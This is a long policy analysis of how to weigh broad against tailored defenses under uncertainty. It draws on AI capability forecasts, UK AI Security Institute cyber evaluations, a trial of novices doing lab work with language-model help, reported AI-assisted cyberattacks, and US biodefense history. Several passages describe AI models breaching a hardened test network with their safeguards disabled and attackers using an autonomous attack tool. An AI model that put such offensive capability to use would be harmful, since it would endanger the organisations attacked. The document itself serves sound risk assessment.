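The same calculation works for intelligence about attackers. In the earlier example with three kinds of attacker, the mixed plan was best, with an expected loss of 40.2. If intelligence could identify the attacker, the agency would buy the cyber-tailored plan against the one limited to cyberattacks, who had a probability of 0.6, and the broad plan against the two who can switch threats. The expected loss would fall to 26, so the intelligence is worth 14.2. All of this value comes from learning whether the attacker can switch, because the broad plan is best against both attackers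 who can.

### Research on catastrophic risks

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which could seriously harm or destroy civilization. Value-of-information calculations normally measure everything in money or utility, but published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett avoided choosing one by measuring how much each dollar reduces the probability of catastrophe. His formula for the value of research is

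E[ *c*ᵦ · (Δₐ/Δᵦ) − *c*ₐ ]

where *c*ᵦ and *c*ₐ are the costs of the most cost-effective option before and after the research, and Δᵦ and Δₐ are the reductions in risk that the two options bring. E again stands for the expected value. For example, if research leads a planner from an option that costs 10 and removes one unit of risk to another that costs 10 and removes 1.5 units, the planner could pay up to 5 for the research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as before.

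Barrett illustrates the choice by comparing a tailored defense with a broad one. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion and protect only against asteroids that astronomers can see well in advance. A year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion, but it would also help after a dark comet's impact or a nuclear war. He assigned wide ranges to the risks and to how well each measure works, then drew 10,000 samples from those ranges.

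Asteroid tracking removes about 20 times as much risk per dollar as the food if the analysis covers only impacts from space, but the food removes about 2.5 times as much as tracking if the analysis also covers nuclear war. Including nuclear war also raises the value of perfect information from $400 million to $2 billion. The numbers are notional, but the reversal matters for AI defense because an agency that assesses threats one at a time will tend to undervalue measures that work against several of them.

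These values are upper limits, since no research removes all uncertainty. The model also leaves out budget limits and the timing of decisions, and treats the risks as independent unless the analyst adds a link between them. Barrett suggests starting with rough ranges for every risk and then using the value of information to decide which to study in depth. That would suit an agency facing many AI threats with few analysts. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* similarly treats the benefit of asteroid detection as the expected value of learning a detection program's results.

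### The record of AI capability forecasts

The value of a forecast depends on its accuracy, and forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) about long-term risks. *Assessing near-term accuracy* scored their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Both overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every technology.

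More recent forecasts show the same error. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

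The benchmark behind this apparent five-year error was small. According to a reader's comment on the post, GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and four earlier models had solved three between them. The median also hid a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030. A planner who used the whole range of forecasts would have been less surprised than one who used only the median.

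The panel has since begun to revisit its long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first update to a question from the panel's first survey in 2025. Such updates show how opinions are changing, but nobody can score the forecasts until their target dates arrive.

Cyber capability matters more directly to the agency. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long human experts would need for the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made that figure public. By February 2026 its internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous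 AI cyber capability advancing?* published the new estimate in May, by which time two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already exceeded both trends.

The shorter estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Results from METR, a nonprofit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply 4.2 months. But AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer tell how much better the models had become.

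AISI also found that its method understated progress. To keep results comparable, it had limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that models process) per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the estimate for the leading models from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

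AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no newer estimate of the doubling time, but a test published in December suggests that progress has stayed fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that, according to the UK's AI minister, models had not been expected to solve the test until the following year.

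However, the network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Since GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, the result is strong evidence that models have improved, but it is much weaker evidence about what they could do to a well-defended company.

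### A trial of novices in the laboratory

People have worried that language models could help amateurs make dangerous viruses, because the models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps people do laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a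 sample came from.

Four people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of those without (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean much. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

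This time, specialists and superforecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. They predicted that 27 percent of those with language models would, and 12 percent of those without. But the results don't rule out their estimate of how much the models help. They expected success to be 2.25 times as common with a model, and the trial's range for that ratio was 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

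The trial's participants also did not have to get materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But people may have become better at using language models since the trial, and the models it used are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The UK government's statement that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them could still be true of some tasks. The trial is a good reason not to infer a novice's success from a model's exam score, but it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a 2026 model.

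It also might not change the agency's plan. Suppose the agency responded to the trial by halving the pathogen's probability to 0.1 and raising the other two probabilities in proportion, to 0.675 and 0.225. The mixed plan would still have the lowest expected loss, at 37.7, compared with 38.3 for the cyber-tailored plan.

### From capability to use

An AI system that can carry out an attack leads to a successful one only if someone dangerous gets access to it, chooses to attack, and succeeds against real defenses. Suppose the capability has a 0.9 chance of existing next year, and these three steps have chances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, each assuming that everything before it has happened. The probability of a successful attack is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.11. Learning that the capability will certainly exist would raise this only to 0.12. Learning that attackers are eager, so that 0.3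 becomes 0.9, would raise it to 0.32. Once a capability is nearly certain, the agency should therefore spend less on forecasting it and more on studying attackers.

The first of these later steps is the easiest to measure. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and remove its safeguards, so the time these models take to match closed ones roughly indicates when a capability will reach attackers. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An agency that sees a worrying test result for a closed model may therefore have about half a year before the capability is widely available, and less if attackers steal the model or get around its safeguards.

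There is also direct evidence that attackers use AI. Canada's government said in late November 2026 that someone apparently using AI tools had breached its export permit system. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks had also disrupted the European Commission and the UK's welfare and pensions department. The attack on the Commission reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program that runs attacks largely on its own. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) adds that Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same program.

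These cases confirm that the threat is real, but they can't be used to score forecasts of attackers' behavior. Scoring a forecast requires a date, a clear definition of an AI-assisted attack, and a reliable count of such attacks. The count is hard to get because victims often have to infer the use of AI from traces in their networks. The forecasting record described above is almost entirely about what AI systems can do, so it gives the agency little guidance on how far to trust a forecast of what attackers will choose to do.

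What officials have learned so far about attackers' use of AI favors broad measures. Canada's government said that many of the attackers' techniques were already well known, and that AI mainly let them find and use weaknesses faster. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended faster patching, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents. Its deputy technology chief acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An agency can follow such advice without knowing which AI-assisted attack will come first.

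### When a warning is worse than none

Free information can't hurt a planner who knows how reliable it is, because the planner can always ignore it. It becomes harmful when the planner trusts it too much. Suppose the agency buys the cyber-tailored plan whenever an alarm sounds and the broad plan whenever it doesn't. If the alarm sounds with probability *s* when the cyberattack is coming and with probability *f* when it isn't, the expected loss is

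44 − 18(*s* − *f*)

The mixed plan, which needs no alarm, has an expected loss of 40.8. Obeying the alarm does better than this only if *s* exceeds *f* by more than about 0.18.

An alarm that rarely sounds can easily fail this test. If *s* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.05, obeying it gives an expected loss of 41.3. The alarm is still useful to an agency that knows it tends to stay silent. When it sounds, the probability of the cyberattack rises to 0.86, so buying the cyber-tailored plan makes sense. When it stays silent, the probability falls only to 0.56, and the mixed plan is still best. An agency that buys the cyber-tailored plan when the alarm sounds and the mixed plan otherwise has an expected loss of 39.9, so the alarm is worth 0.9 to it.

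AISI's capped tests have a similar bias. They can understate capability, since a model that fails with 2.5 million tokens may succeed with 50 million. Officials can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A correction based on last year's models would be too small for this year's. Officials who use biology exam scores to predict what novices can do may make the opposite error and overestimate it. In the running example, both kinds of error increase the loss compared with the mixed plan, by 26 for a false alarm about the cyberattack and by 18 for a missed attack.

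A forecast that places a threat too far in the future does harm if an agency delays its defense because of it. Suppose a defense takes 18 months to build and the agency will need it once AI systems can complete cyber tasks eight times as long as today's. Task length must double three times to reach that point, which takes 24 months at eight months per doubling but only about 14 at 4.7 months per doubling. An agency that believes the first estimate will think it can wait six months before starting. If the second is right, its defense will be ready about ten months too late. An agency that had no forecast and started at once would be only about four months late.

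## The biodefense record: platforms and pathogen-specific countermeasures

The choice between broad and tailored defenses is much older in biology than in AI. For more than 20 years, the United States has bought vaccines and drugs against particular biological weapons, and it has tried several times to build defenses that would work against almost any germ. The record of these programs can't show what a different budget would have achieved, but it provides real prices, development times and reasons for failure in place of the invented ones in the running example.

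### How the defenses work

A *pathogen-specific countermeasure* is a defense tailored to one germ. Most vaccines are of this type. They expose the immune system to a distinctive part of the germ, such as a surface protein, so that the body recognizes the germ later.

A *broad-spectrum* drug or vaccine works against many germs by targeting something they share. Many antibiotics, for example, attack the cell walls that most bacteria have. Viruses have fewer shared targets because they rely on the machinery of the cells they infect, so broad antiviral drugs are harder to find.

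A *platform* is a production method that manufacturers can reuse for many pathogens. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions for a piece of a virus. The patient's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognize it. To make a vaccine against a different virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the process. Each vaccine may still be narrow, so a platform is closer to a real option than to a finished defense. It can protect people only after someone has identified the pathogen and completed the vaccine.

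A *pathogen-agnostic measure* works without anyone knowing which germ is spreading. Ventilation removes or filters air that infected people have breathed out, and respirators (tightly fitting masks) filter the air the wearer breathes in. Sequencing the genetic material in wastewater can reveal an unfamiliar germ before doctors notice unusual patients, but this warning reduces harm only if people can respond with other measures.

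### Buying against a list of threats

After someone mailed anthrax to US politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress wanted countermeasures that companies had little reason to make, because almost nobody would buy them without another attack. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 let the Department of Health and Human Services guarantee a market by promising to buy products that still needed up to ten years of development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* reports that Congress set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases but had removed $1.461 billion of it by 2011.

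The first BioShield contract failed. In November 2004 HHS agreed to pay $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, or $11.70 a dose, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management* describes the supplier, VaxGen, as a small biotechnology company. VaxGen missed a required milestone, and HHS canceled the contract in December 2006. It was the largest BioShield contract at the time, accounting for more than a third of the roughly $2.3 billion awarded.

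The government still stockpiled an older anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but those doses would start to expire in 2008. GAO's *Project Bioshield* testimony warned of potential waste. It also said that using expired vaccine in an emergency would break Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules and could damage public trust because nobody could guarantee that the vaccine still worked.

Stockpiled doses expire, so maintaining a stockpile is a recurring expense. If the 75 million doses had lasted four years, keeping that many in stock would have cost about $220 million a year at the original price. No other buyer shares the expense. The *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025) from the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group that lobbies for this funding, notes that the roughly 30 products BioShield has supported have no commercial market. Congress gave BioShield $780 million in 2022 and $825 million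 in each of 2024 and 2025.

Nearly a decade after the law passed, HHS had committed about $3.3 billion to countermeasures against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. Buying defenses one at a time had produced only a few products, and the Congressional Research Service found that the government still lacked countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most dangerous.

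The gaps include the cost of keeping what the government has already developed. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, runs the stockpile and BARDA, the agency that funds late-stage development of countermeasures. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the stockpile's needs at $2.05 billion for 2027, compared with $750 million in the president's budget for 2026. The office warns that some new products may disappear if the stockpile can't buy them, which would waste the money spent developing them.

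Rebuilding.tech's policy proposal, *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, attributes part of the problem to how officials decide which threats the funding covers. They have been slow to add new threats, which ties up money in programs that may not match future ones. The proposal also criticizes spending most of the money on drugs and vaccines, and recommends letting officials fund other defenses.

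There are still good reasons to stockpile for some threats. Inhaled anthrax can kill within days of the first symptoms and doesn't normally spread from person to person, so almost all the deaths from an attack would come before anyone could develop a new vaccine. Tailored countermeasures can also protect against more threats than planned. The smallpox vaccine that the United States developed for its stockpile also protects against mpox, a related disease, and doctors gave it to people at risk in the 2022 outbreak.

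Nobody has attacked the United States with smallpox, and the record can't show whether the country's stockpile of smallpox countermeasures deterred anyone. Buying it may have been sensible insurance or a waste of money.

### The military's search for broad-spectrum drugs

The US military tried the opposite approach. Check Hayden's *Pentagon Retreats from Biological Attacks Protection Initiative* describes the Transformational Medical Technologies program, which the Department of Defense started in 2006 as a five-year, $1.5 billion project. Its researchers were to sequence the genomes of likely biological weapons, explore new drug technologies and develop treatments that each worked against several bacteria or viruses, especially viruses such as Ebola and Marburg.

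By September 2011 the program no longer existed as a separate effort. None of its antibiotics had reached human trials, and the three drugs that had, including one for Ebola, were each for a single pathogen. The official in charge of the military's chemical and biological defense research merged some of the projects with conventional work and canceled others, including a $24.7 million contract to find antibodies against hemorrhagic fevers.

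Check Hayden reports several reasons for the disappointing results. Regulators were more used to judging drugs for a single disease. Large companies preferred profitable markets and expected the government to buy only limited amounts, so the program relied on small, inexperienced ones. AVI BioPharma, the company behind all three drugs in trials, had never had a drug approved. Its technology, which uses short pieces of genetic material to block a pathogen's genes, had produced few approved drugs anywhere because of safety problems and weak results. The program and the Army still gave AVI a $291 million contract to test its Ebola and Marburg drugs.

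The program did better as a platform than as a source of broad drugs. In May 2009, after swine flu appeared, officials gave AVI BioPharma the contract for a flu drug. Within months the company had designed one from the virus's genetic sequence and tested it in ferrets. Some defense staff saw this as a distraction, because HHS already funded a lot of flu research. David Hough, the program's manager, argued that the program as a whole had been worthwhile, and he thought the military could now respond to a deadly germ nobody had seen before. The flu drug is weak support for that, because a test in ferrets doesn't show that a drug would work in people. But the drug is some evidence that making narrow drugs quickly was more achievable than making one drug that works against many viruses.

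### mRNA vaccines in 2020

COVID-19 was a much better test of the platform idea. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 10, 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's mRNA vaccine 66 days later, on March 16. The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine on December 11, 336 days after the sequence appeared, and Moderna's a week later. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the previous record, had taken about four years. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told BioSpace that mRNA vaccines are estimated to have saved around 3 million lives in the United States (*After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back*, 2026).

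The 336 days do not include years of earlier research. Outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, had led researchers to study the spike protein that these viruses use to enter cells. The protein changes shape during entry, and antibodies against the later shape are much less useful. By 2017, researchers working on MERS had found two small changes that hold the spike in its earlier shape, and both mRNA vaccines used the same method. Other scientists had spent decades learning how to keep mRNA from causing inflammation and how to get it into cells.

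The platform therefore shortened the last part of the work, but researchers still had to know which part of the virus to put in the vaccine. They lack that knowledge for HIV, and they still have no effective vaccine even though they have been able to read its genome since the 1980s.

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's 2020 program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, also supported several platforms, one of which was mRNA, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov't Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025). No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine for any disease at that point, so mRNA's success looks much more obvious now than it did when officials had to choose.

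### Preparing before the pathogen is known

The *prototype-pathogen approach* is a deliberate attempt to repeat the coronavirus research. The viruses that infect people belong to about two dozen families. Researchers choose one or two members of each family, work out which part of the virus a vaccine should target, and take a trial vaccine through early human tests. If a relative of that virus later causes an outbreak, they should be able to adapt the vaccine instead of starting from scratch. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), built its pandemic planning around this approach after COVID-19 emerged.

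The approach hedges across viral families but does little against bacteria or toxins. Researchers may also learn less than they hoped about one member of a family from a vaccine for another.

The *100 Days Mission* aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine research, proposed it in 2021, and the G7 governments supported it that year. Moderna's first trial took 66 days to start, so that schedule would leave 34 days for all human testing, while the large trials in 2020 took months. Regulators could meet the target only by relying heavily on earlier trials of vaccines for related viruses, so the mission depends on something like the prototype approach.

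Extending the running example shows how much the extra speed could reduce losses. Suppose the broad plan's loss of 50 from the pathogen builds up evenly over two years, and a vaccine prevents any further loss once enough people have had a dose. If authorization takes 336 days and vaccination takes another 180, the loss is about 35. If authorization takes 100 days and vaccination still takes 180, the loss is about 19, slightly below the 20 that remains under the bio-tailored plan.

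If keeping the platform ready costs 5 in every future, it is worth having when the probability of the pathogen is above about 0.34 at the 2020 speed, or about 0.16 at the 100-day speed. Both thresholds double if the platform has only a 50 percent chance of producing a working vaccine. Real outbreaks don't do their damage evenly, but in this calculation each of the 180 days after authorization matters as much as each day before it. A government that pays for fast vaccine design but not for factories therefore gets only part of the platform's benefit.

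CEPI continues to fund a range of production methods. In June 2026 it offered POP Biotechnologies up to $9.7 million for a protein-based platform, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*. The company will test the platform first on H5N1 bird flu, and its officials say the platform could also help against "Disease X," a placeholder name for an unknown future disease.

### The US shift from mRNA to whole-virus vaccines

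In 2025 the US government began moving money to a different kind of broad defense, universal vaccines. On May 1, HHS (2025) announced Generation Gold Standard, a program to develop them against flu viruses and coronaviruses. The program makes its vaccines from whole viruses killed with a chemical called beta-propiolactone. HHS planned to start trials of universal flu vaccines in 2026 and aimed for FDA approval in 2029. According to *HHS, NIH Unveil Vaccine Initiative to Protect Against Future Pandemics*, which cites CBS News, the department gave the program $500 million it had intended for new COVID-19 vaccines, apparently without the usual scientific review.

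That same month, HHS canceled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports. On August 5 it announced that it was ending 22 more mRNA vaccine projects under BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. It let a few late-stage contracts finish and did not change other uses of mRNA within the department.

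Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. gave two reasons in the HHS announcement. He said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." He also said the money would go to safer, broader platforms that keep working when viruses mutate.

Scientists told Science News that the government's claims about safety and effectiveness were incorrect (*mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*). Jerome Adams, surgeon general in the first Trump administration, said the decision would lead to deaths (BioPharm International, 2025). Offit told AJMC (2025) that the cuts could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic.

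The claim about flu is hard to defend. In a large trial of adults aged 18 to 64, people who received an mRNA flu vaccine had 34.5 percent fewer confirmed cases of flu-like illness than those who received a standard one. Scott (2026), in *Modified mRNA Influenza Vaccine Shows Superior Efficacy Over Standard Inactivated Vaccine*, adds that the mRNA vaccine fell short on one measure, the immune response to influenza B strains.

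Kennedy's point about mutation is more reasonable. Current mRNA vaccines target particular strains, and manufacturers have to update them. Much of the dispute arises because "broad" has two meanings here. A universal vaccine is a broad product, while mRNA is a broad method for making narrow products. Which is more useful depends on the next pathogen.

| Next pathogen | Universal flu or coronavirus vaccine | mRNA platform |
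|---|---|---|
| Mutated flu virus or coronavirus | Could protect people from the first day, if it works | New vaccine after several months |
| Virus from another well-studied family | Little or no protection | New vaccine after several months |
| Virus that researchers don't know how to target | Little or no protection | Probably no vaccine for years |

The killed-virus method is also a platform, which HHS says it could adapt to other respiratory viruses. It isn't necessarily slow, because Chinese companies started testing killed-virus COVID-19 vaccines in April 2020, about a month after Moderna's first trial began. But manufacturers have to grow the dangerous virus before killing it, which mRNA vaccines don't require.

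The policy's bigger weakness is that it replaces one bet with another. In Scientific American's *Universal Vaccines Have Eluded Scientists for Years*, William Schaffner, an infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University, explained why whole-virus vaccines might work. Killing a virus often breaks it up, which may give the immune system better access to internal parts that stay the same when the virus mutates. He welcomed the investment but said the method might not work, and recommended that several teams try different approaches because the winner is very hard to predict. This argument for hedging applies equally to a government that would fund only mRNA.

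As of autumn 2026, no published trial appears to have shown that a Generation Gold Standard vaccine gives people broad protection. A hospital trial listed by Veeva gives volunteers two doses of one candidate, BPL-1357, 28 days apart and later infects them with a flu virus. The trial can show protection against that virus, but a universal vaccine must also protect against strains that don't exist yet.

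### What followed in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, although the company says officials had earlier told it to apply. The agency reversed its decision a little over a week later, after Moderna promised another study. NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (2026) reports that the episode frightened investors and that Moderna delayed some of its research. Jeff Coller, who studies mRNA at Johns Hopkins University, asked why a small company should expect to succeed if the FDA would turn away Moderna.

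The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously in June that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 50 and over, according to CIDRAP. The FDA approved it on August 5, exactly a year after the cancellations. Weeks later, Moderna and Merck announced good results from a late-stage trial of an mRNA cancer vaccine. One supplier told BioSpace that attitudes toward mRNA were "thawing."

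A pandemic defense platform with commercial customers doesn't depend entirely on the government to keep its factories running and its staff in practice. Sales of flu and cancer vaccines could pay for much of the upkeep of mRNA production, but an anthrax vaccine has no similar commercial support. A private company decides how to use its factories, though, so a government would still have to pay for priority in an emergency.

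NIAID has been moving away from biodefense. In February its staff were told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, which cites *Nature*. NIAID says it is also replacing its three program areas, one of which was biodefense and pandemic preparedness, with two broader ones. Staff also expected a review of existing biodefense grants.

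In *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (2026), the leaders of NIH and NIAID present this as a response to lost public trust. They acknowledge a "breach of trust" and write that NIAID's role is to produce evidence, not to set policy. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also wants more basic research on the immune system, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*.

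Basic research has some merit as a broad defense, since the COVID-19 vaccines relied on a lot of it. But they also relied on work specific to coronaviruses, which researchers did because two coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks. In Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall says few other US agencies have the money or facilities for basic research on these subjects. If the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) stops doing it, a vaccine platform may be ready for the next virus while nobody knows what to put in the vaccine.

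By contrast, ASPR's budget plan, published in July 2026, estimates that the country needs $66.9 billion for countermeasures from 2025 to 2029, about 65 percent of it for emerging diseases and for work that could help against many threats. Pandemic flu accounts for the largest amount of any single threat. If funding stays at the level proposed for 2026, the government will fall $33.5 billion short, and more than four-fifths of that gap is at BARDA.

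The estimate shows what officials would like to buy, which may differ a lot from what they will buy. ASPR made it without considering competing priorities, and BARDA's share would have to rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. The 65 percent also overstates the share for broad defenses, because it includes programs against a single emerging virus. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized the plan for not setting out a cohesive course of action.

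### The limits of breadth

A broad-spectrum medicine is often weaker than a tailored one. Remdesivir, an antiviral drug that blocks an enzyme many viruses need, is an example. In a trial during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about half the patients who received it died, compared with about a third of those who received either of two antibody treatments made for Ebola. But remdesivir was already available for testing when COVID-19 appeared, and the Ebola antibodies were useless against COVID-19.

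Broad protection may also be brief. In February 2026 researchers reported a nasal vaccine that protected mice against several coronaviruses, two kinds of bacteria and an allergen from dust mites. It works by sustaining activity in the *innate* immune system, the body's general defense against anything foreign. According to Live Science's *'Universal' nasal-spray vaccine protects against viruses, bacteria and allergens in mice*, three doses protected the mice for at least three months, but nobody had yet tested it in people. Even if people responded the same way, a government might have to repeat the doses several times a year or wait to give them until an outbreak had started. Three months of protection would still be very useful to nurses waiting for a tailored vaccine.

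Approval is another obstacle, because a company normally proves that a medicine works by testing it on people who have or may catch a particular disease, and nobody can run that test for an unknown disease. Since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve some countermeasures based on animal studies when human trials would be unethical or impractical, but the company still has to name the disease. Developers can get around this by seeking approval for a common illness first. The military program did something similar when it turned to flu in 2009, and Moderna's flu vaccine has now succeeded. But the approval covers only that product, so a vaccine made by the same method for a new virus would need its own authorization.

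Pathogen-agnostic measures avoid most of these problems, since an air filter needs no approval for each new pathogen. But they rarely provide complete protection, and they do nothing for someone who is already ill. They also need to be in place before an outbreak, and the cost of equipping every school and hospital may be much harder to justify in years without an outbreak than funding a research program.

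### Combining the two, and the problem of designed pathogens

The US military's older approach, known as "one bug, one drug," was to develop countermeasures for a list of known weapons. Kevin Wingerd, the medical director of its chemical and biological defense program, argues in an article from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command that this no longer works because scientific advances have made the number of possible threats nearly limitless. The military now describes its policy as a sequence called "Shield and Spear." In *The Shield and The Spear*, Bunja (2026) explains that broad-spectrum tools come first and reduce the damage from an unknown agent, which gives researchers time to develop a targeted defense.

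This resembles the staged plan in the running example and, like that plan, works only if the broad defense lasts until the targeted one is ready. A respirator that protected a nurse for a year would be enough if a vaccine arrived in 336 days. A drug that worked for three months would stop working before the vaccine arrived, unless the 100 Days Mission came close to its target.

Military planners were worried about deliberately designed pathogens well before current AI systems existed. Defense Media Network traces the Transformational Medical Technologies program partly to concern about genetic engineering. AI would strengthen the case for broad countermeasures if it helped attackers design pathogens that existing vaccines don't protect against, because more possible weapons would make each stockpiled product less likely to match the attack. The 2025 trial of novices with language models provides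 little evidence about this, since it tested laboratory work rather than design.

Designed pathogens also create a problem for platforms. The prototype approach depends on a new virus resembling its relatives in the part that the vaccine targets, and an attacker could change that part on purpose. Ventilation and respirators would still work against an airborne version. Anthrax and smallpox also remain available to attackers without any design work. For anthrax, a vaccine that arrives 100 days after the attack would be too late for almost everyone exposed.

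## How governments have used these methods

A government can commission a study that uses one of these methods, require its planners to use the method, or change a decision because of the results. A commissioned study shows that analysts can apply the method, but officials may ignore the results. It is harder to prove that a study changed a decision, because officials usually have several reasons for what they do. RAND wrote many of the accounts of how its own RDM studies influenced decisions. The field's 2019 handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, edited by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, also received funding from RAND and the Dutch water institute Deltares, which both develop these methods.

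### Water and coastal planning

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. The plan did not consider climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate.

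The plan failed in about 120 of the futures, mainly when three conditions occurred together. Precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, how much of it reached the aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then simulated a version in which the agency checked its supplies every five years and took corrective action if the projected shortfall grew too large, which reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version and added some early spending on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25.

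This decision can be traced to the analysis, since the agency chose from the options that RAND had compared. Most of the simulated improvement came from being able to adjust the plan later, on the assumption that managers would act when the shortfall appeared. Real managers might put off an expensive project for another five years.

The Colorado River Basin Study, which the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states completed in 2012, was much larger. According to a presentation by Lempert (2016), analysts tested strategies in 24,000 futures against 26 performance measures, including water supply, energy and recreation. They used the bureau's existing river model, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to trust a new one. The study identified promising combinations of actions but did not choose one. The bureau has since used similar methods in preparing new operating rules for the river's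 reservoirs.

Louisiana used a planning tool developed by RAND to select projects for its 2012 coastal plan, a 50-year, $50 billion program of restoration and flood protection. The legislature approved the plan. State law requires regular updates to it but doesn't require the use of robust decision making.

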